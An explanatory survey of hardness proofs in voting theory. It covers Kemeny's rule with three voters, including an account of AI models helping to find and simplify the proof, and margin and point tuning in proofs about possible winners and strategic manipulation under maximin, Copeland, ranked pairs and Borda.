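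| Voter | Order of the groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | A E F B C D |
| 2 | B D F A C E |
| 3 | C D E A B F |

Each of the 15 contests between groups is decided by two votes to one. For instance, voters 2 and 3 put D above A, and voters 1 and 3 put A above B.

Exactly two orders of the groups contradict as few arcs as possible. The cycles D→A→B→D, E→B→C→E and F→C→D→F have no arc in common, so every order contradicts at least three arcs. The cycles D→A→C→D, E→B→D→E and F→C→E→F have no arc in common either. An order that contradicts only three arcs therefore contradicts exactly one in each of the six cycles, and each of those arcs must belong to a cycle in both lists. Six arcs do, and only two sets of three cover all the cycles:

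- D→A, E→B and F→C, which leaves the order ABCDEF
- B→D, C→D and C→E, which leaves the order DAEBFC

The first order means that the point is on the left, and the second means that it is on the right. Conitzer's construction similarly encodes a variable's value with a cycle of three groups, but the cycle has three equally good orders.

**The whole row of points.** We number the points from 1 to v. Each point's group beats the group of every higher-numbered point. Voters 1 and 3 list the points from 1 to v, and voter 2 lists them from v to 1. Inside each group, voters 1 and 2 rank the members in the same order and voter 3 reverses it. All these contests are again decided two to one.

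Each link between points i and j, with i < j, gets two candidates, l and r. Voter 1 places them among the groups of point i, in the order A l E F B r C D. Voter 3 places them among the groups of point j, in the order C D r E A B l F. Voter 2 places both among the groups of the point halfway between i and j, below B, D and F and above A, C and E.

Voter 2 ranks l and r above all the groups of point i, and voter 3 ranks both below them. Voter 1 therefore decides these contests, where l loses only to A, and r loses to A, B, E and F. In the same way, voter 3 decides the contests at point j, where l beats only F, and r loses only to C and D.

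In a best ranking, l and r each belong inside the groups of one of the link's endpoints. The smallest number of contests that each must contradict there depends on which of the two orders the endpoint's groups have, but not on whether the endpoint is i or j.

| Candidate | Endpoint on the left (ABCDEF) | Endpoint on the right (DAEBFC) |
|---|---|---|
| l | 0 | M |
| r | 2M | M |

Voter 2's placement makes the number of contradicted contests against all the other groups the same whichever endpoint the candidate joins. Between point i and the halfway point, l and r beat every group, and between the halfway point and j they lose to every group. Moving either from i to j therefore first adds contradicted contests and then removes equally many.

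Candidates l and r can each go to the endpoint where they contradict fewer contests. If the link joins the two sides, l goes to the left endpoint and contradicts none, and r goes to the right endpoint and contradicts M, so the total is M. If both endpoints are on the same side, the total is 2M, which is 0 + 2M on the left and M + M on the right. A link between the sides therefore has exactly M fewer contradicted contests than a link within one side.

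Ranking two groups in the wrong order contradicts M² contests. A best ranking therefore keeps the points in order and contradicts only three pairs of groups at each point, the fewest possible. There are fewer than M contests between link candidates, so together they can't outweigh a single link. With M = 1000(v + 1)⁴, one can tell from the Kemeny score of a best ranking whether k links can run between the sides.

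We must still check that no two link candidates have a 3–0 contest. Voters 1 and 3 disagree about the two candidates of the same link. If they both rank a candidate of one link above a candidate of another, then the first link's endpoints have lower or equal numbers and its halfway point is lower. Voter 2 lists the points in reverse, so voter 2 ranks these two candidates the other way.

The argument requires every link to join points at least six places apart, with a whole-numbered point halfway between them. Any network meets this requirement once we renumber its points as 6, 12, 18 and so on, and fill the gaps with unlinked points. A ten-point network then has 60 points, and the resulting election has about five trillion candidates. An NP-hardness proof allows elections this large, but they look nothing like three lists of search results.

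### How the proof came about

Peters reports that the reduction came from GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model running in a mode that encourages it to use many subagents. He had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five voters. He gave this model the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and warned it not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, an approach that earlier models had tried and that he considered a dead end. It found a proof after about 6 hours and 45 minutes. That version needed 26 groups for each point and additional candidates to keep the output ranking in order.

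Peters then went through many rounds of simplification with GPT 5.6 and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Claude Fable 5 also worked on the three-voter case and produced notes and scripts, but made little progress. Given those notes and the five-voter proof, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra produced a three-voter reduction in roughly four hours.

He writes that his own mathematical contribution was mainly to simplify the proof. For example, he came up with the condition on the distance between linked points, which allowed fewer groups and cases. He also formalised the correctness of the reduction in Lean, a computer proof checker, with the help of Claude models.

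### An independent proof

Madarasi proved the same theorem independently, and his manuscript was essentially complete when Peters's appeared. He also starts from the maximum cut problem and uses six groups with two best orders for each point, but his arithmetic is different.

Suppose each point of the network has four links, and let X be the set of points on one side. Counting four links for each point in X counts the links inside X twice, so the number of links between the two sides is 4|X| minus twice the number of links inside X. Madarasi makes the number of contradicted contests follow this formula. One of the six groups at each point has two extra members, so the order for "in X" contradicts 2M fewer contests. Each link has a single candidate, who adds M contradicted contests when both endpoints are in X. Together these lower the number of contradicted contests by M/2 for each link between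 the sides, apart from an error too small to matter.

His construction is much smaller. A ten-point network of this kind gives 461,320 candidates. A fast algorithm can also recover a maximum cut from any best ranking, and the best score alone determines how many links the cut contains.

Madarasi also shows that deciding whether a candidate comes first in some best ranking is Θ₂ᵖ-complete when there are three voters and every contest is decided two to one, as Peters had thought likely. Checking whether a given ranking is a best one is coNP-complete.

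### How large must the majorities be?

Fix the number of voters q at three or more, and suppose that in every contest at least s voters are on the same side, where s is at least half of q. Madarasi proves that Kemeny's rule is then NP-hard if s is at most two-thirds of q, and solvable in polynomial time otherwise.

The easy half follows from the two-thirds bound. If 3s > 2q, every majority is larger than two thirds, so the majority graph has no cycle and matches a ranking. That ranking contradicts no majority and is the only best one.

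For the hard half, suppose first that s is more than q/2. Take the three ballots of a hard three-voter election, copy each 2s − q times, and add 2q − 3s pairs of opposite ballots. The number of voters is 3(2s − q) + 2(2q − 3s) = q. Every majority has 2(2s − q) + (2q − 3s) = s votes, and the best rankings don't change. For example, ten voters and s = 6 require two copies of each ballot and two opposite pairs.

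| Voters | Largest s that is still hard | Smallest s that is easy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 66 | 67 |

When s is exactly half of q, the copying method would give zero copies, so Madarasi uses an extended form of the arc-splitting argument instead. This matters most with four voters. Without ties, every contest among four voters is at least 3–1, where the problem is easy, so any hard election with four voters must contain ties.

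### What follows for other problems

Kemeny's rule is easy to compute with one or two voters and NP-hard with any fixed number from three up. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the hardness from three voters to every larger odd number, and from four voters to every larger even number. A metasearch engine with two sources can return either list, but with three sources no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a best ranking unless P = NP.

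Because every margin in the three-voter elections is 1, the results also apply to Slater's rule. They lower the number of voters for which Slater's rule is known to be hard from seven to three, and they show that the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard even on tournaments of majority dimension 3.

Several published hardness proofs start from Kemeny's rule with four voters, and Peters lists those that give stronger results when they start from three. One concerns the problem of finding a ranking that minimises the largest distance to any voter, where distance is the number of pairs on which two rankings disagree. Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng proved this problem hard for four voters, and their method now proves it hard for three.

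Take three ballots P, Q and R, and make three copies of the candidates. Let three new voters all rank the first copy above the second and the second above the third, and let them order the candidates within the copies as P Q R, Q R P and R P Q. If K is the best Kemeny score for the original ballots, each copy contributes at least K to the sum of the three voters' distances from any output ranking. The sum is therefore at least 3K, so at least one voter is at distance K or more. Keeping the copies in order and using the same best Kemeny ranking within each puts all three voters at distance exactly K. An algorithm that minimises the largest distance would thus also compute K.

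In this construction, all the voters agree on the order of candidates from different copies. Madarasi arranges six copies so that every contest is still two to one and the three ballots are equally far apart, and proves that the problem remains hard.

A ranking is popular if no majority prefers another, assuming each voter prefers rankings closer to their own ballot. Peters concludes from earlier reductions that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can decide whether a popular ranking exists, even for four or five voters.

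Neither three-voter proof covers the Banks set, the tournament equilibrium set or ranked pairs. These rules might be hard even with fewer than the five, seven and eight voters that Bachmeier and colleagues needed.

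## How are margins tuned in proofs about manipulation and incomplete ballots?

Under Kemeny's rule, finding the result is computationally hard even when every ballot is known. Under many other rules, a computer can find the winner quickly, and hard questions arise only when some ballots are not yet fixed. Hardness proofs for these questions tune the margins by adding complete ballots, built with the McGarvey–Debord construction, until the margins are so finely balanced that the unfixed ballots decide the election.

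### Open ballots

Suppose a voter ranks a above b and c but has not compared b with c. Two rankings fit this incomplete ballot, abc and acb. A completion of an election picks one fitting ranking for every incomplete ballot. The possible winner problem is to decide whether a given candidate wins in at least one completion, and the necessary winner problem is to decide whether the candidate wins in every completion. Konczak and Lang introduced both problems in 2005.

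Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, describe how incomplete ballots arise. There may be too many options to rank, or a voter may be unable to compare some of them. An organiser may also collect preferences one question at a time and stop as soon as some candidate is a necessary winner.

Coalitional manipulation is the problem of deciding whether a group of voters, the manipulators, can choose rankings that make c win when they know the complete ballots of all the other voters. It is the special case of the possible winner problem in which each ballot is either complete or entirely open. A hardness proof for manipulation therefore also shows that the possible winner problem is hard. A hardness proof for possible winners doesn't generally carry over to manipulation, because it may use ballots in which only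 selected comparisons are open.

In both problems, "c wins" means that c is the only winner. With small changes to the margins, the proofs also work when c may share the win.

### Copeland's rule and maximin

Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and α points for each tie, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1 that depends on the version of the rule. Ranking candidates by wins minus losses gives the same order as α = ½.

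Maximin, also called minimax, scores each candidate by her worst pairwise margin and elects the candidate with the highest score. A candidate whose worst defeat is by 5 votes scores −5.

Under both rules the winner of a complete election is easy to compute, so the possible winner and manipulation problems are in NP.

### The tuning template

Most hardness proofs for possible winners under margin-based rules follow the same steps.

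1. Encode the choices of a known hard problem in a few incomplete ballots, so that each way of completing a ballot represents one option.
2. Complete these ballots in some default way and compute the margins.
3. Write down the margins that the whole electorate should have while the open ballots are in their default state.
4. Subtract the margins in step 2 from those in step 3, and check that the differences are all even or all odd.
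5. Add complete ballots that produce the differences, which Debord's theorem makes possible, and check that their number is polynomial in the size of the original problem.
6. Return the open ballots to their incomplete state.

The default completion is just a reference point. Nobody has cast those rankings, and a different default would only change the differences in step 4.

The ballots added in step 5 must be complete so that they contribute the same margins in every completion. If one of them left a comparison open, filling it in could shift a margin away from its intended value, and the election would contain a choice with no counterpart in the original problem. With complete ballots, every margin in every completion equals its target plus the change the open ballots make relative to the default. The rule uses only margins, so the winner depends only on those changes.

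Xia and Conitzer state the tuning step as a lemma. They credit it to McGarvey, although it concerns exact margins and his theorem covers only which candidate wins each contest. The lemma bounds the number of added ballots by about the sum, over all contests, of the absolute differences between the current and target margins. These differences must therefore be small, and in most proofs they are at most a small multiple of the number of open ballots.

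### Exact cover as a maximin election

Xia and Conitzer's proof for maximin starts from the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a collection of three-element sets, whether some of them together contain every element exactly once.

Take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets 123, 234, 345 and 456. Only 123 and 456 are disjoint, so they form the only exact cover. The election has nine candidates: the six elements, the candidate c whose chances are in question, a rival w, and a further candidate z. Each set gets one open ballot. The defaults are

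| Set | Default ballot | Open comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | w 1 2 3 c 4 5 6 z | w against 1, 2, 3 and c |
| 234 | w 2 3 4 c 1 5 6 z | w against 2, 3, 4 and c |
| 345 | w 3 4 5 c 1 2 6 z | w against 3, 4, 5 and c |
| 456 | w 4 5 6 c 1 2 3 z | w against 4, 5, 6 and c |

Each of these ballots fixes the order of all candidates except w, which can stand anywhere from first place to just below c. Any completion that places c above w must therefore also place the three elements of the ballot's set above w. Completing a ballot this way will represent choosing its set for the cover.

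The next table gives the target margins, both in general for q elements and t sets and for the case here, where q = 6 and t = 4. A negative entry means the second-named candidate is ahead.

| Contest | Target in general | Target here | Margin in the default ballots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w over c | t + 2q/3 − 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| w over each element | t + 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| z over w | t + 4 | 8 | −4 | 12 |
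| 1 over z | t + 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| z over c | t − 2 | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| z over each other element | −1, 0 or 1 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| c over 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1, 0 or 1 | 0 | 2, 0, −2, −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2, 2, 0, −2 |
| one element over another | −1, 0 or 1 | 0 | from −4 to 4 | from −4 to 4 |

For every t, the t default ballots give margins with the same parity as t. The targets also have this parity, because 2q/3 is even and the last three rows use 0 when t is even and 1 or −1 when t is odd. The differences between the default margins and the targets are therefore even, so McGarvey's couples produce them without an extra voter. Here the differences add up to 92, counting each contest separately, so the election has 92 complete ballots and four open ones. Of the 92 complete ballots, 56 only turn the contests in the last three rows into ties. In general, the number of added ballots grows no faster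 than a constant times q²(q + t), so the translation is fast.

Before anyone changes the default, c and each element have a worst margin of −6, against w. Candidate w has a worst margin of −8, against z, and z has a worst margin of −8, against element 1. No open ballot affects either of these last two contests, so w and z can never win.

Each open ballot on which c rises above w improves c's margin against w by 2 and does the same for the three elements of the ballot's set. The table shows what happens if w stays first on the other ballots.

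| Sets whose ballots rank c above w | Score of c | Scores of elements 1 to 6 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −6 | −6, −6, −6, −6, −6, −6 | c and all the elements |
| 123 | −4 | −4, −4, −4, −6, −6, −6 | c, 1, 2, 3 |
| 123, 234 | −2 | −4, −2, −2, −4, −6, −6 | c, 2, 3 |
| 123, 456 | −2 | −4, −4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | c |
| all four | −2 | −4, −2, 0, 0, −2, −4 | 3, 4 |

The four ballots have 5⁴ = 625 completions, and c is the sole winner only in the one given by the exact cover, because ranking any element above w on a third ballot would give that element a score of at least −2.

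Candidate c's defeat by z keeps her score from rising above −2, which she reaches after two ballots. Without that defeat, ranking c above w on the ballots for 123, 234 and 456 would raise her score to 0, while no element would score above −2. She would then win even though the three sets overlap, so the election could give the wrong answer for collections that have no exact cover.

The general argument has the same form. Let r be the number of open ballots on which c is above w, and assume there are at least six elements.

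- If r = 0, c's score is −(t + 2q/3 − 2), which is at most −(t + 2), and every element does at least that well.
- If r is between 1 and q/3 − 1, c's score is at most −t, and the elements in any chosen set have at least −t.
- If r is more than q/3, the chosen sets contain more than q elements with repeats counted, so some element has risen above w at least twice. Its score is at least −(t − 2), which is the highest that c can reach.
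- If r = q/3, c's score is exactly −(t − 2). She wins alone only if no element has risen twice, and q/3 sets of three without overlaps cover all q elements.

Conversely, if there is an exact cover, the ballots can be completed so that c wins. Deciding whether c is a possible winner under maximin is therefore NP-complete, even if every ballot has at most four open comparisons. For the version in which c may share the win, Xia and Conitzer lower w's target margin over the elements from t + 2 to t.

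### How little has to be open

Xia and Conitzer use the same template for ranked pairs and for knockout competitions with a fixed draw. For Copeland's rule they write out the complete ballots. Their proofs for Copeland's rule and ranked pairs need at most eight open comparisons per ballot.

Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, looked for the smallest number of open comparisons per ballot that makes it hard to decide whether a candidate can still win. For maximin the number is two, since a fast network-flow algorithm decides the question when each ballot has at most one. For Copeland's rule, one is enough when a tie is worth strictly between 0 and 1 points, and two are needed when a tie is worth 0 or 1. Their Copeland proof for one open comparison sets every contest to a tie or a margin of 2, so completing a single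 ballot the other way changes a margin by 2 and can turn a win into a tie.

The necessary winner problem has a fast algorithm under maximin, but Xia and Conitzer prove that it is coNP-complete under Copeland's rule and ranked pairs.

### Two manipulators under Copeland's rule

In a manipulation proof, the other voters' ballots are complete and the manipulators' ballots are entirely open. No default completion is needed, because k manipulators can change any margin by at most k. The proof can fix a contest's result by giving it a margin larger than k, or keep the margin small enough for the manipulators to change the result.

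Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, proved that manipulation by two voters is NP-complete under Copeland's rule for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1 except ½. Copeland's rule was the first for which manipulation was known to be easy for a single voter but hard for a coalition of fixed size whose members each have one vote.

The elections have two manipulators and an even number of other voters. Before the manipulators vote, contests whose outcome must not change have margins of 4, and contests that the manipulators can influence have margins of 2 or 0. The favoured candidate p loses one contest by 2. Both manipulators rank p first, which turns this defeat into a tie and gives p a final score of L. They succeed if no other candidate scores above L.

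For α below ½, the proof again reduces from exact cover, with q elements and t sets. Each set has a candidate who starts 3 − 3α points above L and beats the set's three element candidates by 2 each. She loses 1 − α points when a win becomes a tie, so she needs three ties to come down to L. Each tie with an element candidate gives that candidate α points, and element candidates start at L − α, so each can have only one such tie. A set candidate can instead tie with some of three helper candidates, but a chain of further contests then passes α points to one particular candidate, who can receive them at most t − q/3 times. At least q/3 set candidates must therefore get all their ties from element candidates. The element candidates can have only q such ties in total, so exactly q/3 set candidates do this, and their sets form an exact cover.

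A Copeland score counts wins, so the margins alone don't set the starting scores. Faliszewski and colleagues set them by adding many dummy candidates and choosing how many of these each important candidate beats. The dummies win only about half of their contests with one another, so their scores stay far below those of the important candidates.

Fractional starting scores are harder to arrange because the manipulators could break a tie with a dummy. To give a candidate α extra points, the proof adds a candidate who beats her by 2 and whose own score is 1 − α above L. The manipulators have to turn that defeat into a tie to bring the added candidate down to L, and the tie gives her the α points.

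For α above ½ they use a different reduction, because at these values, when a win becomes a tie, the winner loses fewer points than the other candidate gains. A later proof by the same researchers covers α = 0 and α = 1. The remaining value, ½, is apparently the one Copeland had in mind. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) lists it as unsolved, and *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) still excludes it from the known hardness results.

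### Maximin and ranked pairs

Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues (2009), in *Complexity of Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under Some Common Voting Rules*, proved that manipulation under maximin is NP-complete for any fixed number of manipulators from two up. They start from a directed graph with four marked points and the question whether it contains a path from u to u′ and a path from v to v′ that share no point. The points become candidates, and there is one more candidate, c. For two manipulators, the other voters produce these margins:

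| Contest | Margin |
|---|---|
| every other candidate over c | 8 |
| v′ over u, and u′ over v | 8 |
| s over t, for each arc s→t of the graph | 6 |
| all other contests | 0 |

With k manipulators, the margins of 8 become 4k and the margin of 6 becomes 2k + 2.

Both manipulators rank c first, so c's score rises from −8 to −6. For c to win alone, every other candidate must lose some pairwise contest by 8 or more. An arc s→t of the graph gives t such a defeat only if both manipulators rank s above t. Candidate u also has a special defeat by v′, which stays large enough if just one manipulator ranks v′ above u. The same holds for v and its special defeat by u′.

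Suppose the manipulators succeed. Start from any candidate except c, move to someone who beats her by 8 or more, and repeat. The walk eventually repeats a candidate, which gives a cycle. If the cycle contained only arcs of the graph, both manipulators would agree with every arc, which is impossible for a ranking. If it contained exactly one of the special contests, the manipulator who agreed with that contest would agree with the whole cycle, which is also impossible. So it contains both, and removing them leaves a path from u to u′ and a path from v to v′ with no vertex in common.

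Conversely, if the two paths exist, one manipulator ranks the path from u above the path from v, and the other does the reverse. Each agrees with one of the special contests, and both agree with the arcs on the paths. They can rank the remaining candidates below the paths, each under a candidate who beats her. This strategy needs two manipulators because a single one would have to agree with both special contests and hence with a cycle, which no ranking can do.

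Ranked pairs is NP-hard to manipulate even for one voter. Xia, Conitzer and colleagues prove this in the workshop version of their paper by a reduction from 3SAT that uses margins of 30, 20, 10 and 0. One voter changes each margin by only 1, so they can't change the order between these levels, but they can split the contests at 20 into some at 21 and some at 19. For each clause, a candidate d beats c, the candidate the manipulator wants to elect, by 20. This margin falls to 19 once the manipulator ranks c first. If the clause contains "x is true", a chain of wins leads from c to d. Every win in the chain has a margin of 30, except that "x is true" beats "x is false" by 20.

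A manipulator who ranks "x is true" above "x is false" raises that link to 21. Ranked pairs then accepts the whole chain before it reaches d's win over c, and rejects that win because it would complete a cycle. If the manipulator reverses the two, the link falls to 19 and ranked pairs accepts d's win first under some order of the tied contests, so c is no longer the only winner. For c to be the only winner, each clause therefore needs at least one chain that the manipulator has strengthened. A variant of the chain handles "x is false".

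| Rule | Open comparisons per ballot that make possible winner hard | Manipulators that make manipulation hard |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 2 (easy with 1) | 2 |
| Copeland, 0 < α < 1 | 1 | 2 (α = ½ unsettled in 2016) |
| Copeland, α = 0 or 1 | 2 (easy with 1) | 2 |
| Ranked pairs | at most 8 | 1 |

Some margin-based rules are computationally easy to manipulate even though a proof can choose any margins. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) gives a polynomial-time method, for any number of manipulators, for Schulze's rule, which compares candidates by the strength of chains of wins between them. Debord's theorem supplies the same tables of margins for this rule as for ranked pairs, but no table can encode an NP-hard problem in the manipulators' choices unless P = NP.

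### Do tuned electorates tell us anything about real ones?

One objection to these proofs is that such electorates would never occur in practice. In the exact-cover example, 92 of the 96 voters serve only to adjust margins, and many of them cancel each other out in every contest but one. The objection to the ballots themselves is easy to answer. Maximin gives the same result for any votes with the same margins, so more natural ballots with those margins could replace the strange ones, if any exist.

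The margins themselves are a more serious problem, because the proofs need many candidates to be almost level. Suppose k manipulators want c to win under maximin, and let s be c's score before they vote. They all rank c first, so c finishes at s + k, while any rival's score changes by at most k. If every rival starts below s, c wins however the manipulators rank the others. If some rival starts at s + 2k or higher, c can't win alone. Deciding whether c can win alone can therefore be difficult only when the leading rival starts somewhere from s to s + 2k − 1. With two manipulators and 10,000 other voters, all the starting scores are even, so the leading rival must be level with c or ahead by 2. Few large elections are that close, and in the rest the manipulators can find the answer by computing the scores.

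Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, give fast algorithms for the difficult cases of Borda, maximin and plurality with a runoff, and bound their error. According to Xia and colleagues, the maximin algorithm needs at most twice the minimum number of manipulators, and the Borda algorithm needs at most one extra. For Borda, *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) cites experiments by Davies and others in which two simple greedy methods manipulated elections successfully. It concludes that the rule's NP-hardness offers very little defence in practice.

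This undermines the original motive for much of the research. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Bartholdi, Orlin, Tovey and Trick hoped that computational difficulty might stop voters from finding out how. That would require manipulation to be hard in most elections where it matters, but NP-hardness concerns only the worst inputs, and failing on rare tuned instances would hardly deter a manipulator who succeeds elsewhere.

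Ranked pairs is the strongest candidate for an exception. Xia and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish elections in which one manipulator is enough from elections in which more than N^(1−ε) are needed, where N is the size of the other voters' profile and ε is any positive constant. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a coalition within a reasonable factor of the smallest one, as the maximin algorithm does. The proof relies on the fact that, under ranked pairs, any coalition that can succeed can do so with identical ballots. But the elections in this proof are tuned too, and the theorem does not show how often voters would face similar ones.

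Hardness is unwelcome for possible winners, because the person doing the computing is usually an organiser with a legitimate reason to know who can still win, so it is better if the hard elections are artificial. Xia and Conitzer note that when the number of candidates is bounded and all votes count equally, both the possible and the necessary winner problems have fast algorithms for every rule whose winner is easy to compute. All the reductions need the number of candidates to grow with the size of the hard problem, as in the exact-cover election, which has q + 3 candidates. If voters are placed on a line, *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) gives fast algorithms for some rules that award points by position. An organiser with many candidates and no such structure still has no method that is certain to be fast, but a fast method that works on most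 elections may be enough.

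## How are points tuned under Borda and other positional rules?

Maximin, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs depend only on margins, so a proof about them only needs to construct votes with the right margins. Positional rules instead award points by place, as many contests do. Formula 1 has given 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points to the first ten drivers since 2010, and the Eurovision Song Contest gives 12, 10, and then 8 down to 1. A hardness proof for a positional rule has to construct votes that give each candidate the right total, and for most of these rules the margins don't determine the totals.

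A positional scoring rule assigns points s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ to the m places on a ballot, with s₁ > sₘ. The candidate with the most points across all ballots wins. In this section, m is the number of candidates, including dummies, and N is the number of voters.

| Rule | Points, from first place to last |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, …, 0 |
| k-approval | 1 for each of the first k places, 0 for the rest |
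| Veto | 1, …, 1, 0 |
| Borda | m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0 |

### Borda totals and margins

Recall that a candidate's Borda total is a term that is the same for everybody plus half the sum of her margins:

Borda total = ½ · N(m − 1) + ½ · (sum of her margins).

Each pairwise contest adds w to one candidate's margin sum and −w to the other's, so the margin sums of all the candidates add up to zero. Tuning Borda totals therefore means moving points from some candidates to others.

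McGarvey's pair of voters for the arc from a to b shifts exactly one Borda point from b to a. With two voters and m candidates, each candidate's score is m − 1 plus half its margin sum. The margin sum is 2 for a, −2 for b and 0 for everyone else, so a gets m points, b gets m − 2 and the others get m − 1.

*The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) splits the margins among three candidates into a part that fixes the Borda totals and a cyclic part, equal to the average margin around the circle, that doesn't affect them. For the nine voters with a beating b by 3, b beating c by 1 and c beating a by 5, the average is 3, and subtracting it leaves 0, −2 and 2. The Borda totals are 8 for a, 8 for b and 11 for c, and the remainders are two thirds of the differences between them. A circle of equal margins can't change these totals, because each candidate gains as much from one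 neighbour as they lose to the other.

Even a single ranking has a cyclic part. The ballot abc has margins of 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and −1 for c over a, and the cyclic part is their average, 1/3. On one ballot the Borda part is always larger than the cyclic part. Over many ballots the Borda parts can cancel while the cyclic parts add up, and then the majorities form a cycle, as in Condorcet's three ballots.

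### Three candidates and a dummy

Suppose we want c₁ to finish 3 points above some base score, c₂ to finish 1 point above it, and c₃ to finish exactly on it. This is impossible with only three candidates. Each ballot gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so the three scores must sum to a multiple of 3. The scores we want sum to three times the base plus 4, which is never a multiple of 3.

A dummy candidate d absorbs the difference in points. We use three pairs of votes for the arc from c₁ to d and one pair for the arc from c₂ to d.

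| Ballots | Copies | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ d c₂ c₃ and c₃ c₂ c₁ d | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| c₂ d c₁ c₃ and c₃ c₁ c₂ d | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **13** | **12** | **8** |

The base is 12, and the dummy ends up 4 points below it, which is the sum of the offsets. If some offsets are negative, we can raise all the offsets by the same number and lower the base to match. Raising them further also lowers the dummy's score as far as a proof requires. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) gives this method, which takes two ballots for each point of offset.

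Couples also have a predictable effect when candidates are eliminated. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda total and recounts the ballots among the rest. Deleting a candidate removes her contests and leaves every other margin unchanged, so a couple for u over v helps u only while v remains. Davies and colleagues use this to prove that Baldwin's rule is NP-hard to manipulate even for a single voter. They again reduce from the exact cover problem, using a candidate for each set and each element. The ballots include 2m couples for each element over each set that contains it. If a set's candidate is eliminated, its three elements lose 2m points relative to most of the field, which is enough for them to be eliminated next.

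### Why couples fail for other rules

A couple works under Borda because Borda points fall in equal steps, so only the sum of a candidate's two places matters. In the couple for a over b, the two places add up to m for a, m + 2 for b and m + 1 for everyone else. Under other rules the individual places matter. With four candidates, the couple abcd and dcab has these results:

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
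|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-approval | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Veto | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under 2-approval the couple has no effect at all, and under plurality it helps d as much as a.

The replacement starts from all m rotations of any ranking of the m candidates, made by repeatedly moving the top candidate to the bottom. Every candidate occupies every place exactly once, so every total is s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ. In the rotation where b is in place j and a is directly below, swapping the two raises a's total by sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁, lowers b's by the same amount, and changes no other total. Swapping two candidates who are not neighbours also works, and transfers the difference between the points for their two places. *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules* (2014) describes this operation as a transfer of points, and notes that neither candidate needs to have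 any points for it to work.

The following ballots give c₁, c₂ and c₃ offsets of 3, 1 and 0 under 2-approval. The four rotations c₁c₂c₃d, c₂c₃dc₁, c₃dc₁c₂ and dc₁c₂c₃ give every candidate two points. Swapping d and c₁ on the third ballot turns it into c₃c₁dc₂, so this block of four ballots now gives c₁ three points and d one. The full profile has three of these blocks and one block that raises c₂ in the same way, starting from a ranking with c₂ directly below d. Its 16 ballots give c₁ 11 points, c₂ 9, c₃ 8 and d 4.

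### The general lemma

The following lemma, proved with rotations and swaps, holds for every positional scoring rule. If there is at least one dummy, then for any integer offsets Xᵢ there is a list of complete ballots that gives each real candidate cᵢ λ + Xᵢ points, for some common base λ, and every dummy fewer than λ. The number of ballots is polynomial in m and the sum of the absolute values of the offsets. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2014) state the lemma in this form in *Kernelization Complexity of Possible Winner and Coalitional Manipulation Problems in Voting*.

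The lemma needs a convention about the scale of the points. If a rule gives 4, 2 and 0 points, every total is even, so an offset of 1 is impossible. Adding the same number to all the points, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the winner. One can therefore rescale them first, using one of two conventions.

- Dey and Misra set the points for last place to 0 and divide all the points by their greatest common divisor. The steps between neighbouring places then have no common divisor above 1, so some combination of swaps moves exactly one point. With 5, 2 and 0 points the steps are 3 and 2, and a candidate gains one point by winning a swap at the top and losing one at the bottom.
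- Dey, Misra and Narahari divide by the smallest positive number of points, which turns 5, 2 and 0 into 2.5, 1 and 0. A single swap at the last step then moves exactly one point. The unit is coarser, but a proof can choose its offsets in that unit.

Moving one point per swap takes too long when the offsets are huge. If a rule gives points such as 2ᵐ, 2ᵐ⁻¹ and so on, an offset of 2ᵐ would take exponentially many swaps. *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections* (Betzler and Dorn, 2009) avoids this by writing each offset as a short sum of the rule's own point values, so that one swap produces each term, however large.

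Their proofs use the lemma to limit how many points each rival can gain. Every incomplete ballot fixes the position of c, the candidate whose chances are in question, so her final total is known in advance. The complete ballots determine the most points each rival can collect from the incomplete ballots without overtaking c, just as they set target margins in the proofs about maximin.

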